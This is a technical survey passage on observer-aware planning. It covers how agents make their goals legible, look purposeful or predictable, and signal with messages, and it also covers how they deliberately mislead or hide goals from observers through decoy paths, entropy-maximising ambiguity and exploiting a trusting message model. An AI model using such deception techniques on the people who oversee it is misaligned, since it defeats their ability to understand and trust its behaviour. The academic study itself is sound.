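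*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer model based on Q-values. For each goal, the model takes the Q-value of each action so far, subtracts the Q-value of the best action available at that step, and sums the differences. The total is zero for perfect behaviour and negative otherwise, and the probability of the goal is proportional to its prior times the exponential of this total. When actions are deterministic and future costs are not discounted, the magnitude of the total equals the waste that Dragan and Srinivasa measure. In the two-goal example, the model gives a belief of 0.731 after one step, the same as the noisy-rational observer with β = 1.

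The two methods give different results when goals differ in how many good moves they allow. Suppose that going up is the only good first move for goal M, but one of two equally good first moves for goal L. An agent that goes up has not fallen short for either goal, so the total is zero for both and the odds stay even. A noisy-rational observer with a high β expects the move with probability close to 1 under M and close to ½ under L, so it raises its belief in M to about ⅔.

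The goal-recognition method of Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, also favours M in cases like this. For each goal G, it compares the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O with the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

An ordinary planner can find both costs, so the method needs two planning runs for each goal and no model of the agent's policy. In one example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals and does not take a shortest path to any of them. After six moves, the cheapest plan for goal A that fits the observations costs 11.2, and the cheapest plan that does not fit them costs 8.1. For goal C the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, the observations have a likelihood of about 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C. The agent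 is heading to E, which becomes clearly the most likely goal only after the eleventh move.

Ramírez and Geffner assume that actions have deterministic effects, and they compare only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that does not. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, their formula gives the observations a probability of 1/2, whereas summing over the plans would give 1/4. The formula also scores the whole sequence of observations instead of updating a previous belief, so an OAMDP planner that uses it for B may have to keep the entire history.

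In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), an agent called Alice knows her goal, and a second agent, Bob, has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains without Bob or a model of him. Her training adds a weighted term to the task reward, the mutual information between her goal and her action given the state. This measures how much, on average, the action reduces uncertainty about the goal for someone who knows how she behaves under each goal. Alice learns to share her goal if the weight is positive and to hide it if the weight is negative.

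On the first step of the two-goal example, Alice's action carries 1 bit of information about her goal if she always steps toward it, about 0.16 bits if she does so with probability 0.731, and zero if she behaves the same way for both goals. It also carries 1 bit if she always steps toward the wrong goal, since an observer who knew this habit could infer her goal with certainty, although a noisy-rational observer would be misled. Strouse and colleagues treat the information as an upper limit on what Bob can infer, since he may be unable to decode everything Alice's behaviour reveals. The measure is therefore more dependable for hiding a goal than for sharing it, because when her actions carry zero information, no observer can use them to guess the goal better than chance. Strouse and colleagues also offer a second measure, based on the states Alice visits, for observers who cannot see actions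 such as the forces in a robot's joints.

Miura and Zilberstein regard the mutual-information method as defining beliefs implicitly. But the method is not itself a belief function, because it scores Alice's policies for all goals together and does not give Bob's belief after a particular history.

### When the assumed observer is wrong

In the basic model, the agent gets no feedback from the observer. It computes the observer's belief from B, so if B is wrong, nothing during execution will correct the error. The effect on the plan depends on how B is wrong.

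An error in β makes the agent misjudge how much its actions reveal. Suppose the agent in the two-goal example is heading for Y but wants the observer to be at least 95% sure of X before it turns round. If the planner assumes β = 3, one step toward X is enough. For a real observer with β = 1, that step raises the belief in X to only 0.731, so the agent turns too soon. If the planner assumes β = 1 and the observer has β = 3, the agent takes three steps toward X when one would do, and loses an extra point for each.

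For an agent meant to stay ambiguous, underestimating β is more dangerous than overestimating it. The planner may allow a step toward the true goal because it expects the observer to be 73% sure of that goal, when the observer will actually be 95% sure. The assumed rationality β also affects whether the agent signals at all. If it is close to zero, the planner predicts that no detour short enough to be acceptable will change the observer's belief much, so the agent acts as if it were unobserved.

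β has no natural default value, because its effect depends on the units of the rewards in the observer's MDPs. Doubling those rewards has the same effect as doubling β. Miura and Zilberstein use β = 1 in most of their problems but 0.25 for the car, where values differ much more. If two of the car's actions differ only by one step at a bad speed, a loss of 4 points, β = 0.25 makes the better action 2.7 times as probable. With β = 1 it would be 55 times as probable, and a single step at a bad speed could almost settle the pedestrian's belief. β can also be fitted to human judgements. In one experiment, Baker and colleagues best matched people's guesses as they watched with β = 2, using a version of the model where goals can change. With β = 2, the belief after one step in the two-goal example would be 0.881.

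A missing type can do more harm, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types in Θ. Even a move that is unlikely under every type raises the belief in the type that explains it best. In the maze, a planner with only A and B in Θ expects two moves south to raise the belief in A to 0.72. Suppose that the real observer also considers an agent that wanders at random, which would move south with probability 0.11, and starts with a third of its belief on each type. Its belief in A is still 0.33 after the first move and falls to 0.30 after the second, when its belief in wandering reaches 0.58. The detour has made B less likely, as the planner intended, but the observer now thinks the agent is probably wandering. If the observer starts with less belief in wandering, this takes more moves, but every such move still favours wandering over A.

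Dragan and Srinivasa found the same problem in robot motion. With two goals and their usual measure of cost, bending the path further away from the wrong goal always raises the legibility score, so the optimiser can keep exaggerating the path without limit. Real observers may stop comparing the two goals and start to think that the robot has broken down or is heading somewhere else. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked 90 people, halfway along a path, to guess where the robot was going, people believed more strongly that it was going to neither goal as the paths became more exaggerated and their cost rose.

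Their limit on unexpected paths keeps the optimiser where the observer model can be trusted, but it does not capture what people think when they see paths beyond the limit. A designer can instead add the missing hypothesis to Θ, as Miura and Zilberstein do with their random type (an agent with β = 0), but this only covers alternatives the designer has thought of.

People also consider goals more complex than a single destination. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down the street, stops, and runs back the other way. Most people would suppose that she had changed her mind or had finished one errand and started another, but an observer who allows only one fixed goal has to treat her behaviour as erratic. In the experiments, models that allowed a change of goal or a stop on the way matched people's judgements significantly better than the model with one fixed goal. A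 robot that swings south to rule out B may therefore appear to have something to fetch in the south. If the observer thinks goals can change, an early signal also loses weight over time, so a robot that made its goal clear at the start may have to signal it again.

An observer model can also go out of date. Cao and colleagues study an agent that makes repeated trips past an observer who learns the true destination after each one and retrains on the full path. In their grid worlds, deceptive methods designed for a fixed observer soon stopped working. Adjusting the agent's policy after every trip helped, but the agent was always responding to what the observer had previously known. Their method also trains the starting policy for these adjustments to account for how the observer will learn, and it deceived the observer for longer. Unlike the agent in the basic model, theirs sees what the observer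 predicted at the end of each trip.

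## Rewards that depend on what the observer believes

The belief function models what the observer concludes from the agent's behaviour, and the reward R determines which conclusions are worth producing. Miura and Zilberstein change R but keep the form of the model, and so obtain most of the behaviours that earlier researchers had studied separately. The table gives the belief part of the reward for each behaviour. The belief b* gives the true type θ* probability 1, and θ₀ is a type that acts at random.

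| Behaviour | Belief reward |
|---|---|
| Legible (Euclidean distance) | −‖b − b*‖ |
| Legible (total variation) | −(1 − b(θ*)) |
| Legible (Kullback–Leibler) | ln b(θ*) |
| Explicable | −b(θ₀) |
| Simulation | b(θ′), for a chosen false type θ′ |
| Dissimulation | −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ) |
| Showing capability | b(θ_capable) |

Predictable behaviour is missing because the observer would have to guess the agent's next action or state, which changes at every step, rather than its type, which stays fixed.

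### Making the true type clear

All three legibility rewards are highest, at zero, when the observer is certain of the true type, but they differ when the observer is uncertain. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. When one of them is b*, it equals 1 − b(θ*), so only the belief in the true type matters. The Euclidean distance also depends on how the observer divides the remaining belief among the wrong types. For the same belief in the true type, the distance is smaller when the rest is split between two wrong types than when it is all on one. An agent with this reward may therefore take extra steps to shift the observer's belief from one wrong type to another.

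The Kullback–Leibler reward depends only on b(θ*), but it falls without limit as that belief approaches zero. In the two-goal example, if an agent bound for X faces an undecided observer with β = 1, one step toward X raises the observer's belief in X from 0.5 to 0.731. The agent gains 0.23 under total variation and 0.38 under Kullback–Leibler. If the observer starts out 99% sure of Y, the same step raises the belief in X only from 0.01 to 0.027, and the gain is 0.017 under total variation but 0.98 under Kullback–Leibler. The designer's choice of distance therefore affects whether the agent gains more by informing undecided observers, as under total variation, or badly mistaken ones, as under Kullback–Leibler.

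A reward can also have a cut-off. MacNally and colleagues measured legibility by the cost the agent incurs before the observer's belief in its goal passes a threshold, so the agent's later actions don't make it more legible.

A legibility reward produces the detour to the south in the maze, and it produces a different kind of signal in Miura and Zilberstein's blocks problem. A robot has four lettered blocks and has to spell either ARMS or RAMS. Every action has a cost of 1. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails with probability 0.1, and the block then falls on the table. The robot's true goal is ARMS. Unstacking S is the lowest-cost way to begin, but it is also the best first step towards RAMS, so it does little to distinguish the two goals. The most legible policy starts by stacking R on top of A, which makes the cost of finishing RAMS higher than the cost of finishing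 ARMS. The agent in the maze makes its goal clear by moving away from the alternative, whereas the robot changes the world to make the alternative less attractive. The observer can see that an agent bound for RAMS would have had little reason to do this.

Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, warn that the most legible policy can be arbitrarily bad at the task. Their example is a driver who is not going to yield at an intersection and accelerates to let an oncoming driver know. If only legibility counts, the car does not necessarily slow down even when the car in front of it does. They keep legibility as the objective but limit the loss at each step:

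V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

where the values are those of the ordinary task. A single limit on the whole policy would be closer to what a designer wants, but the standard way to solve that version needs variables for every reachable pair of state and belief, and there may be far too many. The limit at each step is easier to apply and cruder. In the two-goal example, a step the wrong way always loses 1. With δ = 0.5 the agent can never take such a step, and with δ = 1 it can take one every time, so ten steps can lose 10.

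Much of the difficulty comes from tracking the observer's belief. To keep the computation manageable, *Guess what I'm doing* (2022) proposes PoL-MDP, a method that rewards legibility in uncertain environments without explicitly modeling that belief.

### Looking purposeful

The explicability reward builds on Sreedharan and colleagues' measure of explicability, which is the observer's total belief in all the non-random types. That total is 1 − b(θ₀), where θ₀ is the random type, so Miura and Zilberstein penalise b(θ₀). The reward depends only on how strongly the observer believes the agent has a goal, whichever goal that is.

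Suppose the observer in the two-goal example considers three equally likely hypotheses, which are that the agent is heading for X, heading for Y, or choosing each step by coin toss. One step in either direction leaves the belief in the coin-toss hypothesis at 0.33. A second step in the same direction lowers it to 0.29, while a step back raises it to 0.39. An agent heading for X would be just as explicable if it misled the observer by taking both steps toward Y. Explicability depends only on consistency here, so it cannot replace legibility on its own.

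An explicable agent often doesn't need to do anything special. In the maze, it makes steady progress toward its goal, and Miura and Zilberstein found that the best policy for the task alone was also the best for explicability.

### Misleading the observer and hiding the goal

For simulation, the agent's reward increases with the observer's belief in a chosen false type. The formula is the same as the legibility reward with total variation, apart from a constant and the choice of target. For dissimulation, the reward is the entropy of the observer's belief, which is highest when the observer considers all types equally likely.

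Entropy does not depend on which type is the true one. With three possible goals, the entropy is 1 bit if the observer has ruled out the true goal and considers the other two equally likely, and 1.58 bits if the observer considers all three equally likely. An agent that maximises entropy therefore prefers the second case, even though the observer then gives the true goal a one-in-three chance instead of none. The convoy whose enemy sends an assassin to the most likely destination is safer in the first case, because the assassin goes to the wrong place.

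Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, start with a score equal to one minus the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the path with more weight on the early part. An agent can raise this score by either kind of deception, suggesting a false goal or keeping the observer in doubt. In one test, the possible goals lay in opposite directions and the agent could not avoid being seen. The direct path had a legibility of 0.68, while a path that first headed for a decoy had a legibility of 0.23. On the decoy path, the simulated observer was almost certain for several steps in the middle that the decoy was the goal, and came to favor the true goal about three quarters of the way along.

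Cao and colleagues use a deceptive MDP whose types are possible reward functions. A belief-dependent reward accumulates over the steps, much as in an OAMDP. They note that designers usually have to construct this reward by hand because the agent cannot observe it in practice. The noisy-rational observer does not suspect manipulation, but B can also describe an observer who does.

Miura and Zilberstein point out that a dissimulating agent can simply do nothing. If the observer starts with even odds, the entropy is already at its maximum, and any purposeful step can only lower it. Suppose the agent in the two-goal example may also wait, and that waiting is equally likely for both types. Waiting and stepping toward X each have a reward of −1, but the step lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.84. An agent that looks one step ahead and receives a reward of w per bit will take the step only if progress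 toward X is worth more than 0.16w. The reward must therefore include the task and give it enough weight to offset the loss of entropy.

Other belief rewards have a similar gap, though the agent may have to act before it can stop. A simulating agent can go to the decoy and stay there, and the most legible car brakes to a complete stop and then has no incentive to drive on. A reward that depends only on the belief gives an agent no reason to finish a task if finishing wouldn't change the belief.

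Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best when the number of steps is fixed, but it can when the agent is able to end the task early. A positive reward for each step then encourages the agent to prolong the task, while a penalty encourages it to finish sooner. The penalty −b(θ₀) and the reward 1 − b(θ₀) both express explicability, but they can lead to paths of different lengths.

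### Showing what the agent can do

An agent may also want the observer to know what it can do. Miura and Zilberstein change the blocks problem so that block R has an awkward shape and the observer does not know whether the robot can handle it. Picking up R has a cost of 1 for a capable robot and 3 for an incapable one. If the robot gets more reward the more capable it seems, it begins by picking up R and putting it down again.

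The signal probably works because the robot puts the block down again. If the robot has to lift R at some stage anyway, an incapable robot loses nothing by doing it early, apart from any effect of discounting. But if it lifts R an extra time and puts it down, a capable robot loses 2 points and an incapable one loses 4. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only alternative is to get on with the task. A noisy-rational observer with β = 1 then expects the extra lift with probability 0.119 from a capable robot and 0.018 from an incapable one. If the observer starts from even odds, seeing the lift raises its belief that the robot is capable to 0.87. Like the move south in the maze, the lift is a poor choice for both types, but less poor for the type that the agent wants to convey. A robot that should warn people of its limits can use the same two types and earn b(θ_incapable) instead.

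### When the reward arrives

The agent collects its belief reward at every step, so it matters when the observer comes to believe something as well as what the observer believes in the end. The two-goal example shows the effect. The agent is bound for X, so a step toward X costs it 1 and a step toward Y costs it 2, but after each step it also earns w times the observer's belief in Y. The observer has β = 1 and starts with even odds. (In the 2021 definition, the agent earns this reward one step later, which does not affect the calculation if nothing is discounted.)

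If there is only one step to take, the two options are worth

toward X: −1 + 0.269w

toward Y: −2 + 0.731w

The wrong way is better if 0.462w > 1, which means w is above about 2.16. With the normalised weights used earlier (λ on the task and 1 − λ on the belief), this happens when λ is below 0.32.

With two steps there are four plans. The table shows their values for three choices of w.

| Plan | Cost | Belief in Y after each step | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
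|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 2 | 0.269, 0.119 | −1.61 | −1.22 | −0.84 |
| X, Y | 3 | 0.269, 0.5 | −2.23 | −1.46 | −0.69 |
| Y, X | 3 | 0.731, 0.5 | −1.77 | −0.54 | 0.69 |
| Y, Y | 4 | 0.731, 0.881 | −2.39 | −0.78 | 0.84 |

The best plan is X then X when w = 1, Y then X when w = 2, and Y then Y when w = 3. The agent now takes its first step the wrong way once w exceeds 1.19 instead of 2.16, because that single step raises the belief on two occasions. The second wrong step is worth taking only if w exceeds 2.63, because it affects only one reward and the observer is already fairly convinced. With three steps, the threshold for the first wrong step falls to 0.94.

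The order of the steps also matters. Y, X and X, Y carry the same total penalty and leave the observer with the same final belief, but Y, X is always better because the observer is wrong sooner. If the agent earned the reward only once, after the second step, the two would be equally good. The agent would also be more honest at moderate weights. With w = 2 it would go straight toward X, and it would go the wrong way only when w was above 2.63, in which case it would do so on both steps.

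The same reasoning explains why legible agents signal early. The agent incurs a penalty on every step while the observer remains unsure, so if it is going to give up reward to signal, it should usually do so at the start. Dragan and Srinivasa's score for robot motion also favours early signals, but it is an average, so it does not grow with the length of the journey as a sum of rewards can.

### Combining behaviours

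Sreedharan and colleagues argue in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability* that different kinds of interpretable behaviour help people in different ways. For instance, someone who knows an agent's objectives and can anticipate its next moves can plan around it. A designer may well want several kinds at once, and an OAMDP can add their rewards together, but they often conflict.

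The detour in the maze makes the agent more legible but less explicable, because it also makes the agent look random. When Miura and Zilberstein add the random type, θ₀, and combine the two rewards, the agent still makes a detour, but a smaller one. Adding θ₀ changes the legibility reward even without a separate penalty, because belief in θ₀ takes probability away from A.

The robot with the awkward block faces the same problem. Without a penalty for looking random, it can keep picking up R to show that it is capable. Suppose that the observer initially gives the random type a probability of 0.1 and divides the rest equally between capable and incapable, and that a random robot lifts R half the time. One extra lift raises the belief in capability slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48, and lowers the belief in incapability to 0.07, but it also raises the belief in the random type to 0.45. A second lift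 raises the belief in the random type to 0.79 and lowers the belief in capability to 0.20, so the observer now thinks the robot is probably acting at random.

Legibility also trades off against plan length. Persiani and Hellström measured this trade-off on nine standard planning problems. Their method uses an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans that all reach the true goal. It scores each plan by averaging how well an observer could identify the goal after each successive action, then subtracting the plan's length times a penalty κ. It picks the plan with the highest score. Since every candidate reaches the goal, the agent cannot become legible by stopping halfway.

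For each goal, the observer in this method compares the lowest cost of any plan that reaches it with the lowest cost of a plan that also includes the actions seen so far. The closer the ratio of the two is to 1, the more likely the observer considers that goal. As in the maze, the observer is simulated, so the results show how much an agent gives up to be legible if the observer model is right.

The table gives the legibility and length of the chosen plans relative to the optimal plan. Each figure is an average over ten instances with four possible goals, and the observer sees every action.

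| Problem | Legibility, length (κ = 0) | Legibility, length (κ = 0.01) | Legibility, length (κ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32, 1.10 | 1.26, 1.10 | 1.08, 1.03 |
| Logistics | 3.08, 3.21 | 1.43, 1.17 | 1.06, 1.01 |
| Blocks | 2.44, 6.24 | 1.24, 2.54 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Grid | 1.03, 1.35 | 1.00, 1.22 | 1.00, 1.00 |

How much longer a plan must be to become more legible evidently depends on the problem. On the campus, a plan only a tenth longer makes the agent about a third more legible, while on the grid the agent walks a third further for almost no gain. In the blocks and logistics problems, repeating certain loops of actions kept raising the legibility score, as with the robot that keeps picking up R, and the plans grew to three to six times their optimal length. A small penalty brings the logistics plans back to a reasonable length and keeps some of the benefit. The same penalty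 leaves the blocks plans two and a half times too long, and a penalty ten times larger removes the benefit. It is hard to see how a designer could choose one value of κ for all problems in advance.

Considering more candidates made this worse. Without a penalty, raising the number from 50 to 200 increased average legibility from 1.31 to 1.54 times that of the optimal plan, but it also increased average length from 1.36 to 2.09 times that of the optimal plan. When a reward is incomplete, a better optimiser finds more of the odd plans it allows.

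### Several observers

An OAMDP has one observer, but an agent may have both friends and rivals watching. One way to extend the model is to track a separate belief for each observer and add up the rewards based on these beliefs, with positive weights for observers the agent wants to inform and negative weights for those it wants to mislead. This helps only if the observers form different beliefs, because a rival who sees the same behaviour as a friend and interprets it the same way will learn the same things.

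Two observers might interpret the same action differently. Suppose that in the two-goal example the friend has β = 3 and the rival β = 1, and that the agent, bound for X, wants the friend's belief in X to exceed the rival's by as much as possible. After one step toward X, the beliefs are 0.95 and 0.73, a difference of 0.22. After two, the difference shrinks to 0.12, because the friend was already nearly certain and the rival's belief is still rising. The agent should therefore give only one hint.

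More often, researchers rely on differences in what the observers can see. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, plan for adversaries and partners at once, accounting for what each can sense. An earlier framework from the same group counts possible goals instead of weighing their probabilities. A plan should leave an adversary with at least k possible goals and a partner with at most j.

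Yammanuru and colleagues bring this problem to robot motion. Each observer sees only part of the map and has a motive between −1 and 1. The robot tries to maximise the sum of

motive × legibility, for each friendly observer

|motive| × (1 − legibility), for each hostile observer

where legibility takes into account only the part of the path that the observer sees. If a friend with motive 1 and a rival with motive −1 have the same view, the two terms add up to exactly 1 for every path, so the robot has no reason to prefer any path to another. With unequal motives, the stronger one decides.

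When the observers' views differ, the robot can do much better. In one test, a friendly and a hostile observer watched overlapping areas in front of the goals. On the straight path, legibility was 0.44 for both. A path that used a decoy raised it to 0.54 for the friend and lowered it to 0.29 for the rival. Another path crossed the friend's area but avoided the rival's, so the rival saw nothing, and the friend's score was again 0.54. Yammanuru and colleagues count the rival's legibility as zero in this case, which slightly overstates the result because a rival who sees nothing can still guess. In an OAMDP, such a rival would keep its starting belief.

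The method did worse when one observer's area lay entirely inside the other's. In one case, the friend had a motive of 1 and the rival −0.25, so the path should have favoured the friend. Instead, the method chose a path that veered toward the decoy, and the friend's legibility fell to 0.39, from 0.43 on the straight path. Under the objective above, the published scores give a total of 0.57 for the straight path and 0.54 for the chosen one. The likely reason is that the optimiser uses a different reward from the one that defines the problem. For a hostile observer, the optimiser directly rewards belief in the decoy. When the motives are changed to 0.25 for the friend and −1 for the rival, rewarding that belief is closer to the objective, and the chosen path scores 0.72, against 0.68 for the straight one.

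## Messages, limited sight and hidden facts that change

In most of the problems so far, the observer learns only from how the agent carries out its task, tries to infer something that doesn't change, and sees where the agent goes. Three later models each drop one of these assumptions. In communicative OAMDPs the agent can also send messages, in predictable OAMDPs the observer tries to guess the agent's next move, and in partially observable OAMDPs the observer sees only part of what happens.

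### Sending messages

A car has to move into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle while another car approaches. It can slow down or keep to the right to show that it will yield, or it can flash its headlights. Miura and Zilberstein plan for both kinds of signal in their 2024 model. At each step the agent chooses a task action a and a message m, which may be silence. The message does not affect the next state, though the task reward can include a penalty for sending it.

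Formally this is still an OAMDP whose actions are pairs, but the noisy-rational observer cannot interpret messages. It learns from an action only when the action suits some types better than others. If flashing reduces the reward by 0.1 whether or not the car is going to yield, it lowers the Q-value by 0.1 for both types. Both types are then equally likely to flash, so the flash doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

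Messages therefore need a meaning of their own. In the 2024 model, each message is a statement that is true of some types and false of others. The observer assumes that at each step the agent sends a true message with probability α and a false one with probability ε, and otherwise stays silent. If several messages are true, they share α equally, and the false ones share ε. The observer then multiplies this likelihood by that of the action:

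b′(θ) ∝ T_θ(s, a, s′) π̂_θ(a | s) P̂(m | θ) b(θ)

In the maze with five possible goals, the agent is heading for C. Moving north-east makes B and D less likely but does not help tell A, C and E apart. Each goal has a colour and a shape, and the agent can send the message "green", "blue", "square" or "circle". Sending "green" makes E less likely, because A, C and D are green, and sending "square" makes A less likely, because A is a circle.

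The strength of this evidence depends on α and ε, which Miura and Zilberstein set to 0.4 and 0.1 in their experiments. Two of the four messages are true of each goal, so the observer expects "green" with probability 0.2 from an agent heading for a green goal and 0.05 from any other. The remaining details of the example are made up. C and E are the squares, and each north-east move is twice as likely if the agent's goal is A, C or E as if it is B or D. The table shows the observer's beliefs after three silent moves and then the two messages, without counting what the observer could learn from the agent's movement while it sends them.

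| Latest evidence | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three moves north-east | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| "Green" | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "Square" | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The two messages alone would raise the belief in C only to 0.55, and the moves alone would leave it at 0.31.

In Miura and Zilberstein's example, the agent waits before sending "green". They explain that sending it immediately would leave the observer with a high belief in D as well as in A and C, so the agent first moves in a way that lowers the belief in D. This explanation is incomplete, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods, so the final belief is the same in either order. Sending "green" first would also raise the belief in C from 0.20 to 0.29 right away, which should make the agent more legible. Waiting can still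 make sense if sending a message carries a penalty and movement may make it unnecessary, or if the designer particularly wants to avoid a false belief in D.

An agent can exploit this simple noise model. The observer treats every message as new evidence, so sending both messages again would raise the belief in C to 0.88, although a person would learn very little from hearing the same two words again. The observer also trusts a message to the same degree whatever the agent stands to gain from it. An agent that wants to hide its goal can send "blue" on its way to C, and the observer will quadruple the odds on B and E relative to the other goals. Game theorists call messages that carry no penalty "cheap talk", and a listener who knew the agent's interests might ignore them.

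Silence is normally not evidence about the type, because every type stays silent with probability 1 − α − ε. But if no available message is true of some type, the observer expects that type to stay silent, and with these numbers silence doubles the odds of that type. This could happen in Miura and Zilberstein's random test problems, where each message was available with probability 0.8.

Their recycling problem shows why a robot might accept a penalty to send a message. A robot arm sorts food waste, nappies and water bottles into bins, but it sometimes drops an item in the wrong one. The observer is unsure whether the robot knows that nappies belong in the trash, not the compost. Suppose the arm hits the intended bin with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. A robot that has the rule wrong is then three times as likely to drop a nappy in the compost as one that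 knows the rule. An observer who started with even odds and sees this happen therefore believes with probability 0.75 that the robot has the rule wrong. If the robot announced "trash" beforehand, and the observer considers that message eight times as likely from a robot that knows the rule (0.4 against 0.05), this probability falls to 0.27, and the observer concludes that the arm probably missed the intended bin.

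### Guessing the next move

Types do not change, so they are a poor fit for predictability. Miura and Zilberstein considered two ways to express predictability in the 2021 model. The first follows Dragan and colleagues in equating predictable motion with efficient motion. The agent then has a single type and maximises the task reward, which just gives the optimal policy for the task. The second follows Fisac and colleagues and gives the agent a separate type for every possible trajectory. With four moves to choose from at each step, there are more than a trillion sequences of 20 moves. Where chance affects the outcome, the agent also cannot choose its trajectory in advance, so the trajectory is hardly a characteristic of the agent.

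In their 2024 paper on predictability, Lepers and colleagues instead have the observer make a new guess at every step. The observer knows the task and tries to guess either the agent's next action or its next state. Behaviour is predictable to the extent that these guesses are right. A target variable takes the place of the type, and its value depends on the current transition:

ψₜ = φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

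For action predictability φ returns the action aₜ, and for state predictability it returns the next state sₜ₊₁. The observer's beliefs about the two are

b(a) = π̂(a | s)

b(s′) = Σₐ π̂(a | s) T(s, a, s′)

Both depend only on the current state, because the observer already knows the task and expects one fixed policy. The problem is therefore an ordinary MDP. A planner first solves the observer's MDP to find out what the observer expects, then solves a second MDP with the same states and actions.

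The reward is defined for an observer that guesses the most likely value of the target. If k values tie, the observer picks one of them at random, each with probability 1/k. The reward is the probability of a correct guess minus 1. Without discounting, the agent's value is therefore the negative of the expected number of wrong guesses.

Suppose an agent must cross an open room to reach a door three cells to the right and three cells up. While it still has to go both right and up, either move is optimal, and the observer guesses its next move wrong half the time. If the agent goes right until it reaches the far wall and then goes up, the observer makes 1.5 wrong guesses on average. If the agent picks at random between the two optimal moves, the average is about 2.1. The observer makes no wrong guesses in a corridor, so the agent will accept a longer route that goes through a corridor.

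Lepers and colleagues found this preference in their mazes. In one small maze, the predictable policy takes 17 moves instead of 15, and the expected number of wrong guesses falls from 2.9 to 1.5. In the largest, it takes 86 moves instead of 84, and the number falls from 10.5 to 2.7. The comparison is with an agent that chooses at random among optimal moves, and the figures come from the observer model. (Lepers and colleagues also tested the policies on people.)

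An agent that wants its actions to be predictable may take a different route from one that wants its states to be predictable. In one maze, two corridors take the same average time, but one has slippery cells, where the agent slides two cells instead of moving one half of the time. The agent's next action is equally easy to predict in both corridors, so an agent that wants predictable actions has no preference. An agent that wants predictable states avoids the slippery corridor, even though this requires one move the observer does not expect.

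### Predictable policies that never finish

A state-predictable agent may have no reason to finish its task. Lepers and colleagues prove this with a problem that has only two states, a start and a goal. Action a₁ always leaves the agent at the start. Action a₂ takes it to the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it at the start. Each step has a cost, so an agent trying to finish the task would choose a₂, and the observer expects it to. But a₂ will probably leave the agent at the start, so the observer always predicts that state, and the agent can make the prediction certain to be correct by choosing a₁.

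If the agent keeps choosing a₁, the observer is right every time and the agent's value is 0. If it keeps choosing a₂, the observer is right until the agent reaches the goal, and then makes one mistake:

V = 0.9 × (0 + V) + 0.1 × (−1 + 0), so V = −1

The most predictable policy is therefore to stay at the start forever. The observer expects the agent to try for the goal and doesn't notice that it has stopped trying, because any one attempt is unlikely to succeed.

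Action predictability does not have this problem when the observer sees the state. An agent that never finishes must repeatedly pass up an action that the observer expects. The observer may guess wrong each time, so the expected number of wrong guesses grows without limit. In the two-state problem, choosing a₁ would surprise the observer at every step. State predictability also avoids the problem if actions have deterministic effects, because the observer can then tell from the next state that the agent did not do what was expected.

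The usual fix is to add a task cost. If each step has a cost of c and there is no discounting, the total cost of staying at the start grows without limit, while trying for the goal takes ten steps on average and has a value of −1 − 10c. Any positive c is then enough to make the agent try for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever has a total cost of only 100c, so c must be above about 0.0101 before the agent prefers to try.

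A belief penalty at every step does not always rule out endless policies. Lepers and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, which extends the model to limited sight, that infinitely many negative rewards can have a finite sum. In the two-goal example, suppose the agent can keep stepping toward X forever, and its only penalty is the observer's remaining belief in Y. With β = 1, the penalties are 0.269, 0.119, 0.047 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 0.46. To rule out endless policies in general, every step before the end must carry a penalty of at least some fixed positive amount, which a task cost provides.

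### An observer who cannot see everything

Yammanuru and colleagues note that earlier planning research considered limited sight mostly in work on hiding, where a simple solution is a path on which observers see the agent as little as possible. They describe an earlier framework by Kulkarni and colleagues in which several actions can produce the same observation, so the observer can't always tell which one the agent took. An agent that wants to be understood must instead make its signals where the observer can see them.

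The partially observable OAMDP of Lepers and colleagues combines limited sight with uncertain outcomes and a probabilistic observer. It adds a set Ω of observations and a function O(a, s′, o), which gives the probability of observation o when action a leads to state s′. An observation may be the agent's position or "nothing seen". The agent knows the full state and what the observer has seen. The second assumption is reasonable if each cell is either visible or hidden, because the agent can then work out the observation. If the observer may overlook the agent by chance, a real robot would need a way to detect this.

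The observer's belief now covers the whole state, including the agent's position. If the agent's goal is also hidden, it becomes part of the state. After each observation o, the observer updates the belief by

b′(s′) ∝ Σₐ O(a, s′, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) π̂(a | s) b(s)

The observer considers every state the agent may have been in and every action it may have taken, works out where these would lead, and gives more weight to the outcomes that fit the observation. This is called filtering. A robot lost in an office building does a similar calculation in a POMDP, but it knows its own actions, whereas the observer has to guess the agent's actions using π̂.

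The belief about the target follows from the belief about the state. The observer adds up the probabilities of all the transitions that give the target a particular value:

Pr(ψ) = Σ T(s, a, s′) π̂(a | s) b(s), over all s, a, s′ with φ(s, a, s′) = ψ

If the target is the agent's goal, this means adding up, for each goal, the beliefs for every position the agent might be in. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2024), in *Un cadre pour la planification consciente d'un observateur sous observabilité partielle*, describe the target as a convenience, because a designer could write the reward directly in terms of the belief about the state. A planner needs the belief about the state anyway, because two observers may both give a goal a probability of one half but disagree about where the agent is, and the next sighting will then change their beliefs about the goal differently.

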